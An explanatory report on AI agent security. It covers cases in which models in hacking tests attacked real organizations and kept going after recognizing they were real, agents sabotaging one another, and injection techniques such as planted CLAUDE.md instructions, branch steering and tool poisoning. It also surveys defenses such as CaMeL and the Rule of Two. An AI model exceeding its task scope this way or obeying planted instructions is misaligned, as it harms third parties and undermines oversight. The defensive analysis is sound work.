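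A script also can't evaluate whether its instructions make sense. Google's disk-erasure program had no way to recognize that erasing nearly every machine might be a mistake, whereas an agent doing the same job might have flagged the instruction. An agent might also have reported an excessive permission or corrected a bad setting before it caused harm.

Both arguments have some merit. They differ mostly on how often an agent that encounters a configuration error will exploit, ignore or report it.

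### Hacking tests with an open internet connection

The best evidence that an agent can turn a small error into a serious incident comes from tests of hacking ability. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden text. Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, built such exercises for Anthropic around fictional companies. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

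In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations. Anthropic reported a fourth incident in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. No outside attacker took part in any of the four incidents.

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
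|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet analyzed this case in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name, and reached several hundred rows of its data | Recognized the company as real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed, then used one security company's leaked credentials | Explained the signs away and continued |
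| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually recognized the target as real and stopped |

Some of this could have happened without an agent. A conventional attack program aimed at the fictional company's name would also have reached the real company, and the models mostly used basic techniques such as trying weak passwords.

It is much harder to imagine a script doing what Mythos 5 did. The model read in the exercise's documents that employees would install a certain Python package from PyPI. No such package existed there, so the model set out to publish one. Registering required an email address, and the email services it tried required a phone number, so it looked for money to pay for a phone number. When that failed, it found a free email provider and registered. The configuration error gave the model only a network connection,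 and the model worked out the other steps itself.

The error also went unnoticed for months. The earliest known run took place in January, and Anthropic discovered the problem on July 23, when it began searching old transcripts after OpenAI made a similar disclosure. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't detected the intrusions either.

Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Six of them, or about one in 23,500, led to break-ins. Anthropic didn't say in how many runs Claude actually had access, so this rate is not the chance that a model with an open connection will attack someone.

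### Whether the models noticed the error

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents more an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had "arguably reasonably" believed that everything they could reach was a simulation. By September, it had changed its view and attributed the behavior partly to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models. It also regretted relying so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

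The change rests on several experiments with the Mythos 5 transcript. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time, without the rest of the run. The copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly made that judgment in about 1% of its steps. It could recognize the evidence but rarely did so once it was pursuing a plan.

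The researchers also reran the model from the point just before it committed to publishing the package. Adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was real from about 11% to 88%, but the model continued with its plan about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

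A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, and 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. An agent that can notice a configuration error is therefore not a dependable safeguard against it, particularly once the agent has begun to benefit from it.

The internal research model's decision to stop is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the model continued its attack in most of Anthropic's reruns of that transcript.

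These results don't apply directly to an office assistant, because the models were told to break into something and ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic includes in its public products. Anthropic thinks the same behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, which is plausible. It has given the independent evaluator METR access to the transcripts for a separate investigation. In a simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

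### What Meta and Google confirmed

Meta confirmed on August 5 that its Muse Spark model had exploited a vulnerability in another company's systems during a test. A spokesperson told CNN that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given the model internet access (quoted in Willison, 2026). The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that the model also changed the other company's internal systems (cited in Reuters, *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*).

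Google confirmed in September that Gemini models had entered the systems of three companies in May, also during a test by Irregular. According to Willison, the model guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public code repository in the other two. Google said the model ended each intrusion once it determined that the company was real. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that the model retrieved no information.

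OpenAI disclosed a similar case, also involving the evaluator Irregular, in which a fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. Irregular acknowledges in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it unintentionally made internet access available.

Four developers therefore had trouble with the same supplier's tests. This can also happen in ordinary automation when many customers depend on one component, although the companies haven't publicly established that a single setting caused every case. The amount of harm depended on the model. According to Google, Gemini stopped each time, while Opus 4.7 continued in all four of its runs. The tests were different, so this doesn't prove that Gemini is more careful.

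Two other well-known incidents from last summer don't belong in this comparison because neither began with a configuration error. OpenAI's models reached the AI company Hugging Face by exploiting an unknown software vulnerability, and the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access in the test where it misbehaved.

### hackerbot-claw

An attacker can also use an agent to find other people's configuration errors. In late February 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began attacking public projects whose workflows ran strangers' code or text with the project's permissions. Its profile described it as an "autonomous security research agent" running on Claude Opus 4.5. In *hackerbot-claw*, an analysis for the security company StepSecurity, Sharma (2026) found that the account used the same payload throughout but adapted its method to each workflow.

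The number of victims varies even within Sharma's article, which at different points gives at least four, five and at least six compromised projects out of seven. Going through the projects explains most of the difference:

- The attacker's code ran at awesome-go and Akri, and the attacker took over Trivy, a widely used security scanner.
- The code probably also ran at one Microsoft project and one DataDog project, which makes five.
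- RustPython's workflow began to execute the attacker's command, but an encoding mistake stopped it. Counting this partial success makes six.
- At the seventh project, ambient-code, the attack failed.

The count of four probably dates from before the details about Trivy emerged. BoostSecurity's separate investigation, *MegaGame10418*, lists an eighth target (a second DataDog project) but doesn't describe what happened there.

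The reported figure of about 47,000 scanned repositories has less support, as it appears in neither investigation. Sharma mentions 47 sub-patterns in the account's index of workflow errors but doesn't say how many repositories the account searched.

Trivy suffered by far the most damage. The attacker stole a token with extensive permissions and used it to make the project private, delete years of releases and publish a suspicious file for Trivy's code-editor extension. As at Cline, one badly configured workflow exposed a credential that an attacker could use to affect the project's users.

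### How autonomous was it?

The claim of full autonomy comes mainly from the account's own profile. BoostSecurity says the attacker used OpenClaw to find and select targets, and both companies describe the campaign as automated. At awesome-go, the account made six attempts in 18 hours, changing its approach until the last two worked. Either an agent alone or a person with an agent's help could have done that.

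Some evidence points to a person's involvement. A Trivy maintainer concluded from the project's audit logs that the same attacker had probably used another account, MegaGame10418, against Trivy about five hours before the main campaign. BoostSecurity found that this account had tried the same technique on a New Relic test project a month earlier, which suggests somebody had been preparing for weeks. Neither company published logs from the agent itself, so it's unclear which decisions a model made.

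The attacker also didn't need an agent to find the errors. BoostSecurity's scanner, which matches known patterns, had flagged Trivy's workflow on November 29, 2025, three months before the attack. An agent may have helped more with turning a known error into a working attack.

A later case has clearer evidence of agents working without an operator. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an intruder who broke into an organization's cloud systems and then set up an AI coding chatbot with written instructions. The resulting agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours and did their own troubleshooting. Ordinary programs can also harvest credentials quickly, though, so we can't tell from the speed alone how much the agents added.

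### The agent that refused

In the failed attack on ambient-code, the defending agent improved the outcome. The project used Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, to review proposed changes. Its workflow had the same setting as Cline's, which let any GitHub user trigger the agent, and it loaded instructions from the version of the project that the attacker had submitted.

The attacker replaced the project's CLAUDE.md file with instructions to alter the project's front page, save the change and post a comment approving the attacker's work. Claude identified the injection, refused to follow it and warned the maintainers not to accept the change. It did the same when the attacker tried a subtler version.

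The workflow barred Claude from writing files or saving changes to the project, which would have protected the code even if the model had followed the injected instructions. Sharma therefore slightly overstates Claude's role by calling its detection the only defense that held. However, the workflow did allow Claude to post comments, so the model's refusal prevented the false approval.

At the other projects, ordinary workflows ran the attacker's code as configured. A script would never have recognized the trick. But two refusals by one model are a small sample, and other Claude models followed instructions in planted project files in the tests by Isbarov and colleagues.

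### Why teams of agents check less

An error does more harm the longer it goes unnoticed, so it matters whether agents check one another's work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine. Each team had a project manager and eight programmers, all using the same Claude model.

In one task, the agents had to build a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient. No program could do both. The test included 100 patients, of whom 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 cost $500 each, and the average was therefore at least

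(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

The agents had to trade off safety against cost, and teams usually chose less safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 1 to 5 points for the remaining two.

Across all five models, single agents scored an average of 24 points higher than teams. In the transcripts, agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, discover that it missed patients, or fix the problem if they did discover it, which may explain the gap. Each agent tended to stay within its own part of the job. Once the researchers accounted for testing, discovery and attempted repairs, the gap fell to about 4 points, so these behaviors statistically explained 84% of it.

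That figure is probably less precise than it looks. Another Claude model classified the behavior in each transcript, and it had access to the run's outcome, which could have influenced its classifications. Stronger support comes from an intervention in which the project manager made one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program. Results improved on most models.

The results were less consistent on the second programming task, a news recommender. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, about 3 points, and diffusion of responsibility explained the differences less well. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had earlier found in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* that teams behaved less ethically than single agents across 12 tasks.

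None of these tasks contained a planted configuration error. A team would probably overlook an error that appears only when its members' work is combined, but this is an inference from the sepsis results. Conventional software has the same weakness when each component passes its own tests and nobody tests them together.

Conflicting instructions are closer to a configuration error. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an Anthropic experiment that put several agents in one codebase and told them to convert it to different programming languages. The agents often tried to stop one another, and some resorted to sabotage. Two scripts with the same conflicting instructions would have kept overwriting each other's files, but they wouldn't have devised ways to disable each other.

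### How instructions pass between agents

An injected instruction can spread if an agent that follows it also repeats it to other agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a report by the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, notes that researchers called this "prompt infection" in 2024. The report also warns that when agents from different organizations communicate, one organization may be unable to see or control how a problem reaches it.

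In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether ideas could spread this way in a group of six coding agents. They gave one agent a belief, instructed it to promote that belief, and let it communicate only through direct messages. They counted another agent as infected if its memory file clearly advocated the belief at the end.

Harmless ideas, such as devotion to whale welfare, spread fairly well. The idea that AI should dominate humans spread among agents using DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those using GPT-5.4 or either of two Claude models. Ideas spread much less when a message had to pass through one intermediary to reach the rest of the group. A short warning in the agents' standing instructions almost completely stopped the spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited", which fits their results.

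False information can also spread between agents through shared memory. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes how a false note in one agent's private memory can enter a shared store and influence an agent that never encountered the original attack. According to the survey, the evidence for self-sustaining spread depends on the experimental set-up.

Agents have also influenced one another outside experiments designed to test this. According to Anderson, OpenAI's agents left messages for each other during the attack on Hugging Face, shared methods and, in at least one case, cited what their peers were doing as a reason to continue. Anderson cautions that agents probably found the messages only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. The agents wrote the messages themselves, so the incident is evidence that agents can spread bad behavior, but not that an attacker's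 instructions would spread as easily.

Computer worms have copied themselves between machines for decades without language models. They normally depend on a particular vulnerability, while a persuasive message could in principle affect agents on different platforms. Experiments so far suggest that differences between models still limit this spread.

### The missing comparison

None of this research compares an agent with a script that has the same job, permissions and configuration error. Srinivasan and colleagues compare agents with other agents, and Anthropic compares Claude models with one another. In the hackerbot-claw case, nobody knows how many projects an ordinary attack program would have compromised with the same list of errors.

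A useful experiment would run AI agents and ordinary automation many times with a configuration error, such as an excessive permission or a wrong list of targets. It would record how many systems each run affected, how badly, and how long the error lasted. It would also have to count the errors that agents reported or repaired, because public incident reports leave those out.

An agent that repairs most configuration errors can still do more damage on average than a script that repairs none. Suppose a script does one unit of damage each time it meets an error, while an agent repairs nine errors out of ten but does 20 units of damage through the tenth. The agent then averages 0.1 × 20 = 2 units per error, twice as much as the script. If it did only five units of damage through the tenth error, the average would be 0.5, and the agent would be safer.

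## Can agents be protected against instructions planted in what they read?

Developers protect agents in three main ways. They train the model to ignore instructions planted in what it reads, add filters to catch those instructions, and restrict what the agent can do after it reads something a stranger may have written. Training and filters make a successful attack less likely. Restrictions can make some attacks impossible however the model behaves, but they also stop the agent from doing some of the work its owner wants.

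### Training models to rank instructions

OpenAI trains its models on an "instruction hierarchy", which ranks instructions by source. The system message comes first, then the application's developer, then the user, and last tool results, such as web pages and emails.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking precisely. Let B₀ be the set of all responses the model could give. Going down the ranking, let Cᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions from source i. Then

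Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any response is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

The model follows a lower-ranked instruction only if it doesn't conflict with a higher-ranked one. If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, the model does not follow the user's request.

This settles conflicts between instructions, but a planted instruction often doesn't conflict with any other. If the owner asks the assistant to send some invoices to a supplier, and an email asks it to send a copy to an outside address, the assistant can do both. So the model also has to learn that the content it reads may inform a task but not add to it, which takes some judgment about what the user meant.

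The OpenAI researchers trained GPT-5 Mini on simple tasks that a short program could grade, such as keeping a password secret. During training, a second model wrote low-ranked messages, checked whether GPT-5 Mini gave in, and revised them. Some tasks only looked forbidden, and refusing those counted as a failure. Without these tasks, the model learned to refuse too much.

Afterwards, 127 paid attackers tried to break the model's rules, revising their messages as they went. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks with the original model and 11.7% with the trained one. Most of these tasks involved rules such as a banned word, so they are only indirect evidence about agents. Resistance to planted instructions rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's own test and from 88% to 91% on a public one. Science and math scores hardly changed, but the model's win rate in chat against OpenAI's older o1 fell from 71%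 to 66%.

OpenAI has since trained newer models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol still failed against 3.77% of indirect attacks, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports 99.79% resistance, or a failure rate of 0.21%. This is one-eighteenth of the earlier rate, but the test used the same family of attacker as the training. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within about 330 tries.

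### What the training fails to teach

A model can learn to recognize the usual wording of an attack without learning what makes it an attack. Yang, Ou and colleagues argue in *CoDeL* (2026) that most training uses obvious injections, so the model fails when an attacker hides the goal in a plausible workflow and delays the harmful step for several turns.

Training agents on more attacks doesn't necessarily protect them. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which it made agents easier to hijack. A large collection may contain the same attack thousands of times in different words.

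He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, tried to address both problems. Their method, RETA, teaches a model to check whether each instruction it finds is relevant to the user's task, and rewards the simulated attacker for varying its attacks. Six kinds of adaptive attack succeeded on average 2.92% of the time against one model and 3.75% against another, while the models kept most of their usefulness. The attackers had no access to the models' internals, so someone with a copy of a model might succeed more often.

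Other researchers have changed how the model represents text. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes one design that adds a signal to every token showing its rank, and another that transforms the numbers representing data tokens so they differ from those representing instructions. Both designs represent the word "send" differently in an order and in a news story, but the model still has to learn to treat them differently. The paper also cites evidence that people can override the rankings in deployed models by claiming expertise or authority.

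### Filters around the model

A filter can check what goes into the model or what comes out. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples, including DataFilter, a separate model that reads the user's request alongside the untrusted text and removes planted instructions while keeping what the task needs. Methods that need less compute leave the text in place and mark it as untrusted, or repeat the user's request after it.

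A filter built on a language model helps because the attacker has to fool two models instead of one, but the filter can make the same kind of mistake as the agent. Filters designed for chatbots, which are trained to spot unsafe conversation, do especially poorly. Across 41,824 attacked runs, *INFUSE* found that they worked badly on instructions hidden in an agent's surroundings. A request to forward an invoice, for example, contains nothing such a filter would normally flag. Stricter standing instructions worked better than any other single measure in the study, though their effect on usefulness varied between models.

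In OpenAI's experiment, a second copy of the trained model monitored each response for violations of the ranking. This cut the human attackers' success from 11.7% of tasks to 7.1%, but required an extra model call for every response. On fixed tests, most of the added safeguards barely improved the trained model's resistance and reduced its other abilities, and a few made it less resistant. Guo and colleagues found the monitor most useful against attackers who kept adapting.

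How much a safeguard helps also depends on where the agent operates. VentureBeat reports that safeguards lowered the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, measured across 200 attempts, from 78.6% to 57.1%. No attack on the newer Opus 5 succeeded in Anthropic's browsing test with the strongest protections on.

Filters can also block harmless text. If an assistant reads 200 emails a day, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of them will raise about two false alarms a day, and the assistant's owner may eventually turn the filter off.

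### How to read a defense's test score

Attackers who study a defense and adapt to it have defeated many published defenses that did well in tests that used a fixed set of attacks. If no attacks succeed in such a test, the defense stops those attacks, but the result is weak evidence that it will stop others.

PIGuard, a classifier built to detect injections, blocked every fixed attack on an agent using GPT-4o-mini. When *AutoDojo* (2026) rewrote the attacks, with only a few queries to another model, 28.0% succeeded. Comparing defenses therefore requires knowing whether the attacker in each test knew about the defense, could see its responses and had many attempts, because an adaptive test with a weak attacker can be nearly as misleading as a fixed one.

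Defenses outside the model need the same scrutiny. Progent, which checks an agent's tool calls against fixed rules, cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2% in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). An adaptive attack did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. These results are encouraging, but the researchers wrote the adaptive attack by hand, and a trained attacker might succeed more often.

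### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, does not depend on the model recognizing an attack. It builds on Willison's "dual LLM" proposal from 2023, in which one model has the tools and another reads the untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL and proposes an extension to it.

Suppose an owner tells an agent to email the budget to the address in Sam's meeting notes. CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

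1. A planning model receives the request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program that opens the notes, extracts an email address, opens the budget and sends it to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It opens the notes and stores their text under a name, without showing the text to the planning model.
3. A reading model, which has no tools, receives the notes and returns an email address.
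4. The interpreter labels the address with where it came from and who may read it. It labels the budget too, and anything computed from labeled data inherits the labels.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter applies a rule. The rule is a small function that looks at the tool, the recipient, the attachment and their labels, then allows or refuses the action.

Suppose someone has added a paragraph to the notes telling the agent to forward the owner's tax returns as well. The reading model might accept the instruction, but it can't open files or send email. The planning model, which could have written those steps, never receives the paragraph, so nothing in the notes can add a second email to the program.

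### Which attacks remain

The planted paragraph can still make the reading model return the attacker's address. The program then runs as planned and sends the budget to the attacker. An attacker who can edit the notes doesn't need an injection, because replacing the address has the same effect.

The rules have to stop this. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a rule against sending direct messages to a recipient taken from untrusted data. An equivalent rule for email would prevent the theft, but it would also block the owner's request, because the owner asked the agent to use an address from the file. A looser rule could allow recipients who already have permission to read the budget. That works if the recipient in the notes is a colleague, but not if the recipient is a new client, in which case a person has to check the address.

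Planted text can also change what an email says. If the owner had asked the agent to email a summary of the notes, the attacker could have changed the summary even if the owner had chosen the recipient.

The attacker may also be able to choose between steps already in the program. Suppose the plan sends the budget to the board if the notes mark it as final, and back to Sam if they don't. An attacker can then change where it goes by putting a false sentence in the notes. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call this "branch steering". They built a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked it because its plan included a step for dismissing cookie notices. They tried two extra checks, and the attack got past at least one version of each.

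CaMeL also depends on its trusted inputs being safe. If an owner pastes text from a website into the request, that text goes directly to the planning model. The planning model also reads tool descriptions, so the tool poisoning that Invariant Labs demonstrated could still work unless someone has checked the descriptions first.

Protecting each agent separately can still leave a team of agents vulnerable. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave each of three agents its own CaMeL protection and asked the team to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. One agent read a database containing a planted instruction, and a coordinating agent included the resulting summary in its message to a third agent, which handled notifications. The third agent treated the whole message as a trusted request, so its planning model read the planted instruction and the agent emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.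 The researchers fixed this by making agents send instructions and data separately, with an interpreter that prevents the two from being mixed.

### What CaMeL costs

The newest measurements also come from Peters-Gill and colleagues, who tested five models in teams of agents, with 949 attacked tasks for each model and set-up. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of tasks without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own protection, and 0.0% with the separate channels for instructions and data.

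Most of that improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without CaMeL, the attacks worked on Claude Fable 5 only 1.5% of the time and never on GPT-5.5, so the benchmark can't show much benefit for current models. The benchmark also used fixed attacks, which an adaptive attacker would improve on. The researchers ran CaMeL without any rules about data, so the results measure only the separation of planning from reading. That set-up would not have stopped the budget from going to the wrong address.

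Giving each agent CaMeL lowered the success rate on 112 professional tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the strongest models tested, the drop was 13.4 points. Separating instructions from data between agents lowered those two models' success rates by less than one additional point. The researchers first had to document the format of every tool's results, because the planning model has to write code for handling a tool's output before seeing any of it.

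Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect this way because they normally look at the screen before each step. Foerster and colleagues had the planning model write programs in advance to handle many possible screens. These programs averaged 213 lines, about four times as long as those for simpler agents with well-defined tools.

On 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without protection, the version protected by CaMeL succeeded 28% of the time on the first attempt and 57% within five attempts. The paper's headline figure is 57%, which applies only if someone can pick out the successful attempt. CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. Fides, a similar system that calls the planning model again at every step, used 29.6 times as many.

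Some of these drawbacks should shrink. Stronger models generally lost less performance, and Nikolaou and colleagues found a way to check a whole plan before any tool runs. This avoids running a long task that would break a rule at the last step, and gives the planning model a chance to repair the plan. However, the check can reject some safe plans because it simplifies loops.

### Meta's Rule of Two

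A developer can also limit an agent without building anything as elaborate as CaMeL. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have no more than two of the following properties in a session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It can access private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, which normally means a person approves its actions. The rule resembles Willison's three conditions for data theft, but its last property is broader because it covers an agent that deletes files as well as one that leaks them.

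Meta gives three ways to apply the rule to an email assistant. The assistant could read only messages from trusted senders, work without access to private data, or send mail to untrusted recipients only after a person has checked the draft. The first option does not fully protect the assistant, because a trusted colleague may forward a stranger's text.

The budget request has all three properties because the agent must read notes that someone else may have edited, open a private document and send it. Under the Rule of Two, as under CaMeL's strict rule, a person therefore checks the address.

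The rule has another gap because it applies only within a single session. Meta suggests starting a new session with a fresh context, but an agent with long-term memory may carry a stranger's text into that session through its saved notes. Meta gives no test results for the rule and presents it as a supplement to other protections.

### Six design patterns

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the similar principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. The paper describes six ways to build agents, most of which enforce this to some degree by limiting the range of tasks the agent can do.

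| Pattern | How it limits the agent | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Influence the choice through the user's own request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading anything | Change the details, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Get a document wrongly counted |
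| Dual LLM | The model with tools handles untrusted text only by name | Change the text behind the name |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a full program first, as in CaMeL | Change the data the program uses |
| Context minimization | The platform removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Plant text in the data that remains |

The map-reduce pattern suits an agent that collects this month's invoices for an accounting department. A model looks at each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can plant instructions in a file to get it included, but could also do that by sending a fake invoice. The planted instructions can't make the agent search for other documents.

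These patterns take less work to implement than the full CaMeL system, and they are probably the best choice for a business that needs an agent for one well-defined job. They are much less useful to someone who wants one assistant for everything. This loss is harder to measure than a drop in a benchmark score because it consists of requests the agent can no longer accept.

### Why people approve too readily

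CaMeL's stricter rules and the Rule of Two both rely on human approval in difficult cases. Approval works well if the person sees the important details and has time to think about them, but often they don't. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions, and Meta says its Rule of Two can fail if a user blindly confirms a warning.

Approving an agent's requests quickly is usually sensible. Suppose an agent asks for approval 50 times a day, and one request in 5,000 is malicious. A user who checks each request for 20 seconds will spend about 28 hours over 100 days to catch one attack. During that time, the user will also approve thousands of harmless requests and get used to saying yes.

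Checking approval requests carefully doesn't help users if the requests hide the problem. SmarterArticles describes a 2025 demonstration in which Invariant Labs used a poisoned tool description to make an agent send a user's WhatsApp history to an attacker. The agent sent it through a tool the user had already approved, and the user never had to approve anything that looked suspicious.

A platform can make approval more useful by asking for it less often and giving more detail when it does. Using CaMeL's labels, it could let the agent email a known colleague without asking. Before the agent sends the budget, the platform could show the owner the full address and explain that it came from Sam's notes. The owner would then know what to check, but might still miss an address that differs from the right one by a single letter.

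### Can developers eliminate the flaw?

Developers have made progress. Anthropic reports that, across its agent safety tests, Claude Opus 5 improved most in resisting injection, with gains in coding, computer use and browsing. In Gray Swan's general test, attacks succeeded less than half as often against Opus 5 as against Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's eighteenfold reduction came between two models released within a few months of each other.

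On the optimistic view, agents can be worth using even if some attacks succeed. Companies let people use email even though some fall for fraudulent messages. If each new generation of models cuts the failure rate severalfold, and a filter and a few rules stop many of the remaining attacks, criminals may find it easier to steal by other means. The theorem by Pant and colleagues, about models that mix instructions and data, rules out only a perfect guarantee, which hardly any security measure offers.

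Sceptics reply that an average failure rate is the wrong measure when an attacker can search for the attacks that work. A model that resists every known attack may have weaknesses nobody has found, and developers have no way to prove otherwise. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point to image recognition, where researchers have tried for more than a decade to stop tiny changes to an image from fooling a model and still haven't solved the problem. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defenses depend on current language models.

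*Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, June 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, an organization that publishes security guidance, called injection an "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative AI. Meta describes injection as a fundamental weakness of all language models, and The Decoder notes that OpenAI has admitted it may never be fully solved.

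The sceptics have the better argument about whether protection can be guaranteed, while the test results support the developers' claim that failures are becoming rarer. Which matters more depends on what the agent can do. A failure rate of 0.2% may be acceptable for an assistant that recommends restaurants, but not for one that can empty a bank account, because an attacker has good reason to try 1,000 times.

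Agents are hardest to protect when the user wants them to follow someone else's instructions. For example, a user might tell an assistant to do whatever the landlord's email asks. CaMeL's planning model can't write the full program without reading the email, and a model trained to ignore instructions in content would refuse the task. To be useful, the agent has to decide which of the landlord's requests the user would accept. Paying the usual rent is probably fine, but a request to pay it into a new account might be fraud. Even a perfect separation of instructions from data wouldn't settle that, because the agent would still have to judge whether to obey a request once it knew who wrote it.

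## Which settings and release practices keep one error from spreading?

An office that uses agents long enough will eventually have one follow a planted instruction or start work with a wrong setting. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026) reports tests by Yang and colleagues with 2,826 malicious skill files, in which the attacks worked on Gemini CLI about 96% of the time and on Qwen Code 72–74% of the time. After an attack works, the damage depends on what the agent can reach and how quickly someone can stop it.

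### Closed defaults

A closed default leaves a function off until somebody turns it on. This stops an error from spreading through neglect, because the function stays off in installations whose owners never open the settings.

With closed defaults, new users face refusals and extra set-up, and the quickest way past a refusal is often to allow everything. Cline's maintainers did roughly that when they let any GitHub user trigger their agent. A closed default also has to apply however the program is installed, and OpenClaw's didn't apply in Docker.

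Default settings also determine what an agent does when it is unsure. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. This depends on the agent detecting its own uncertainty, which the models in the July hacking tests rarely did.

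### Minimum permissions

Giving each agent only the permissions it needs keeps a mistake in one place from becoming an action somewhere else. An email assistant, for example, might only be allowed to read and draft messages. Limiting permissions takes work, because someone has to decide what each agent needs and decide again whenever its job changes.

Limits on an agent's permissions often fail because nobody reviews them again after deployment. The joint guidance describes an imaginary purchasing agent with broad access to a company's finance systems, email and contracts. The company reviews these permissions only once, when it deploys the agent. An attacker later compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the agent is allowed to do all of this.

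ASD's ACSC recommends checking permission at every request and preventing agents from changing their own privileges. But some services don't offer narrow enough permissions, as Cline found with its tokens for the extension stores.

### Isolated execution

A script that searches a sandbox for passwords finds none if the owner hasn't put any there. But an agent in the sandbox can't use the owner's files and programs, so owners tend to share folders with the sandbox until it protects much less than they think.

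Many extensions don't run in a sandbox. Red Hat (2026), in a guide to securing Claude Code plug-ins, warns that every component of a plug-in has all the user's permissions. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, recommends treating the coding agent itself as untrusted code. This is sensible even for someone who trusts the developer, because the agent may act on text written by a stranger.

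A shared component can also connect two environments that seem separate, as Cline's cache did. An agent may also find a weakness in the sandbox's own settings. Mascellino (2026) reports in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* that the UK's NCSC raised this risk in August. Before starting an agent, an administrator can test the sandbox by having a harmless program inside it try to reach the internet and the owner's files. This test would probably have exposed the open connection in Irregular's exercises.

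### Separate and short-lived credentials

If each of 40 assistants has its own token, a stolen token exposes only one assistant, and the administrator can revoke that token while the other 39 assistants keep working.

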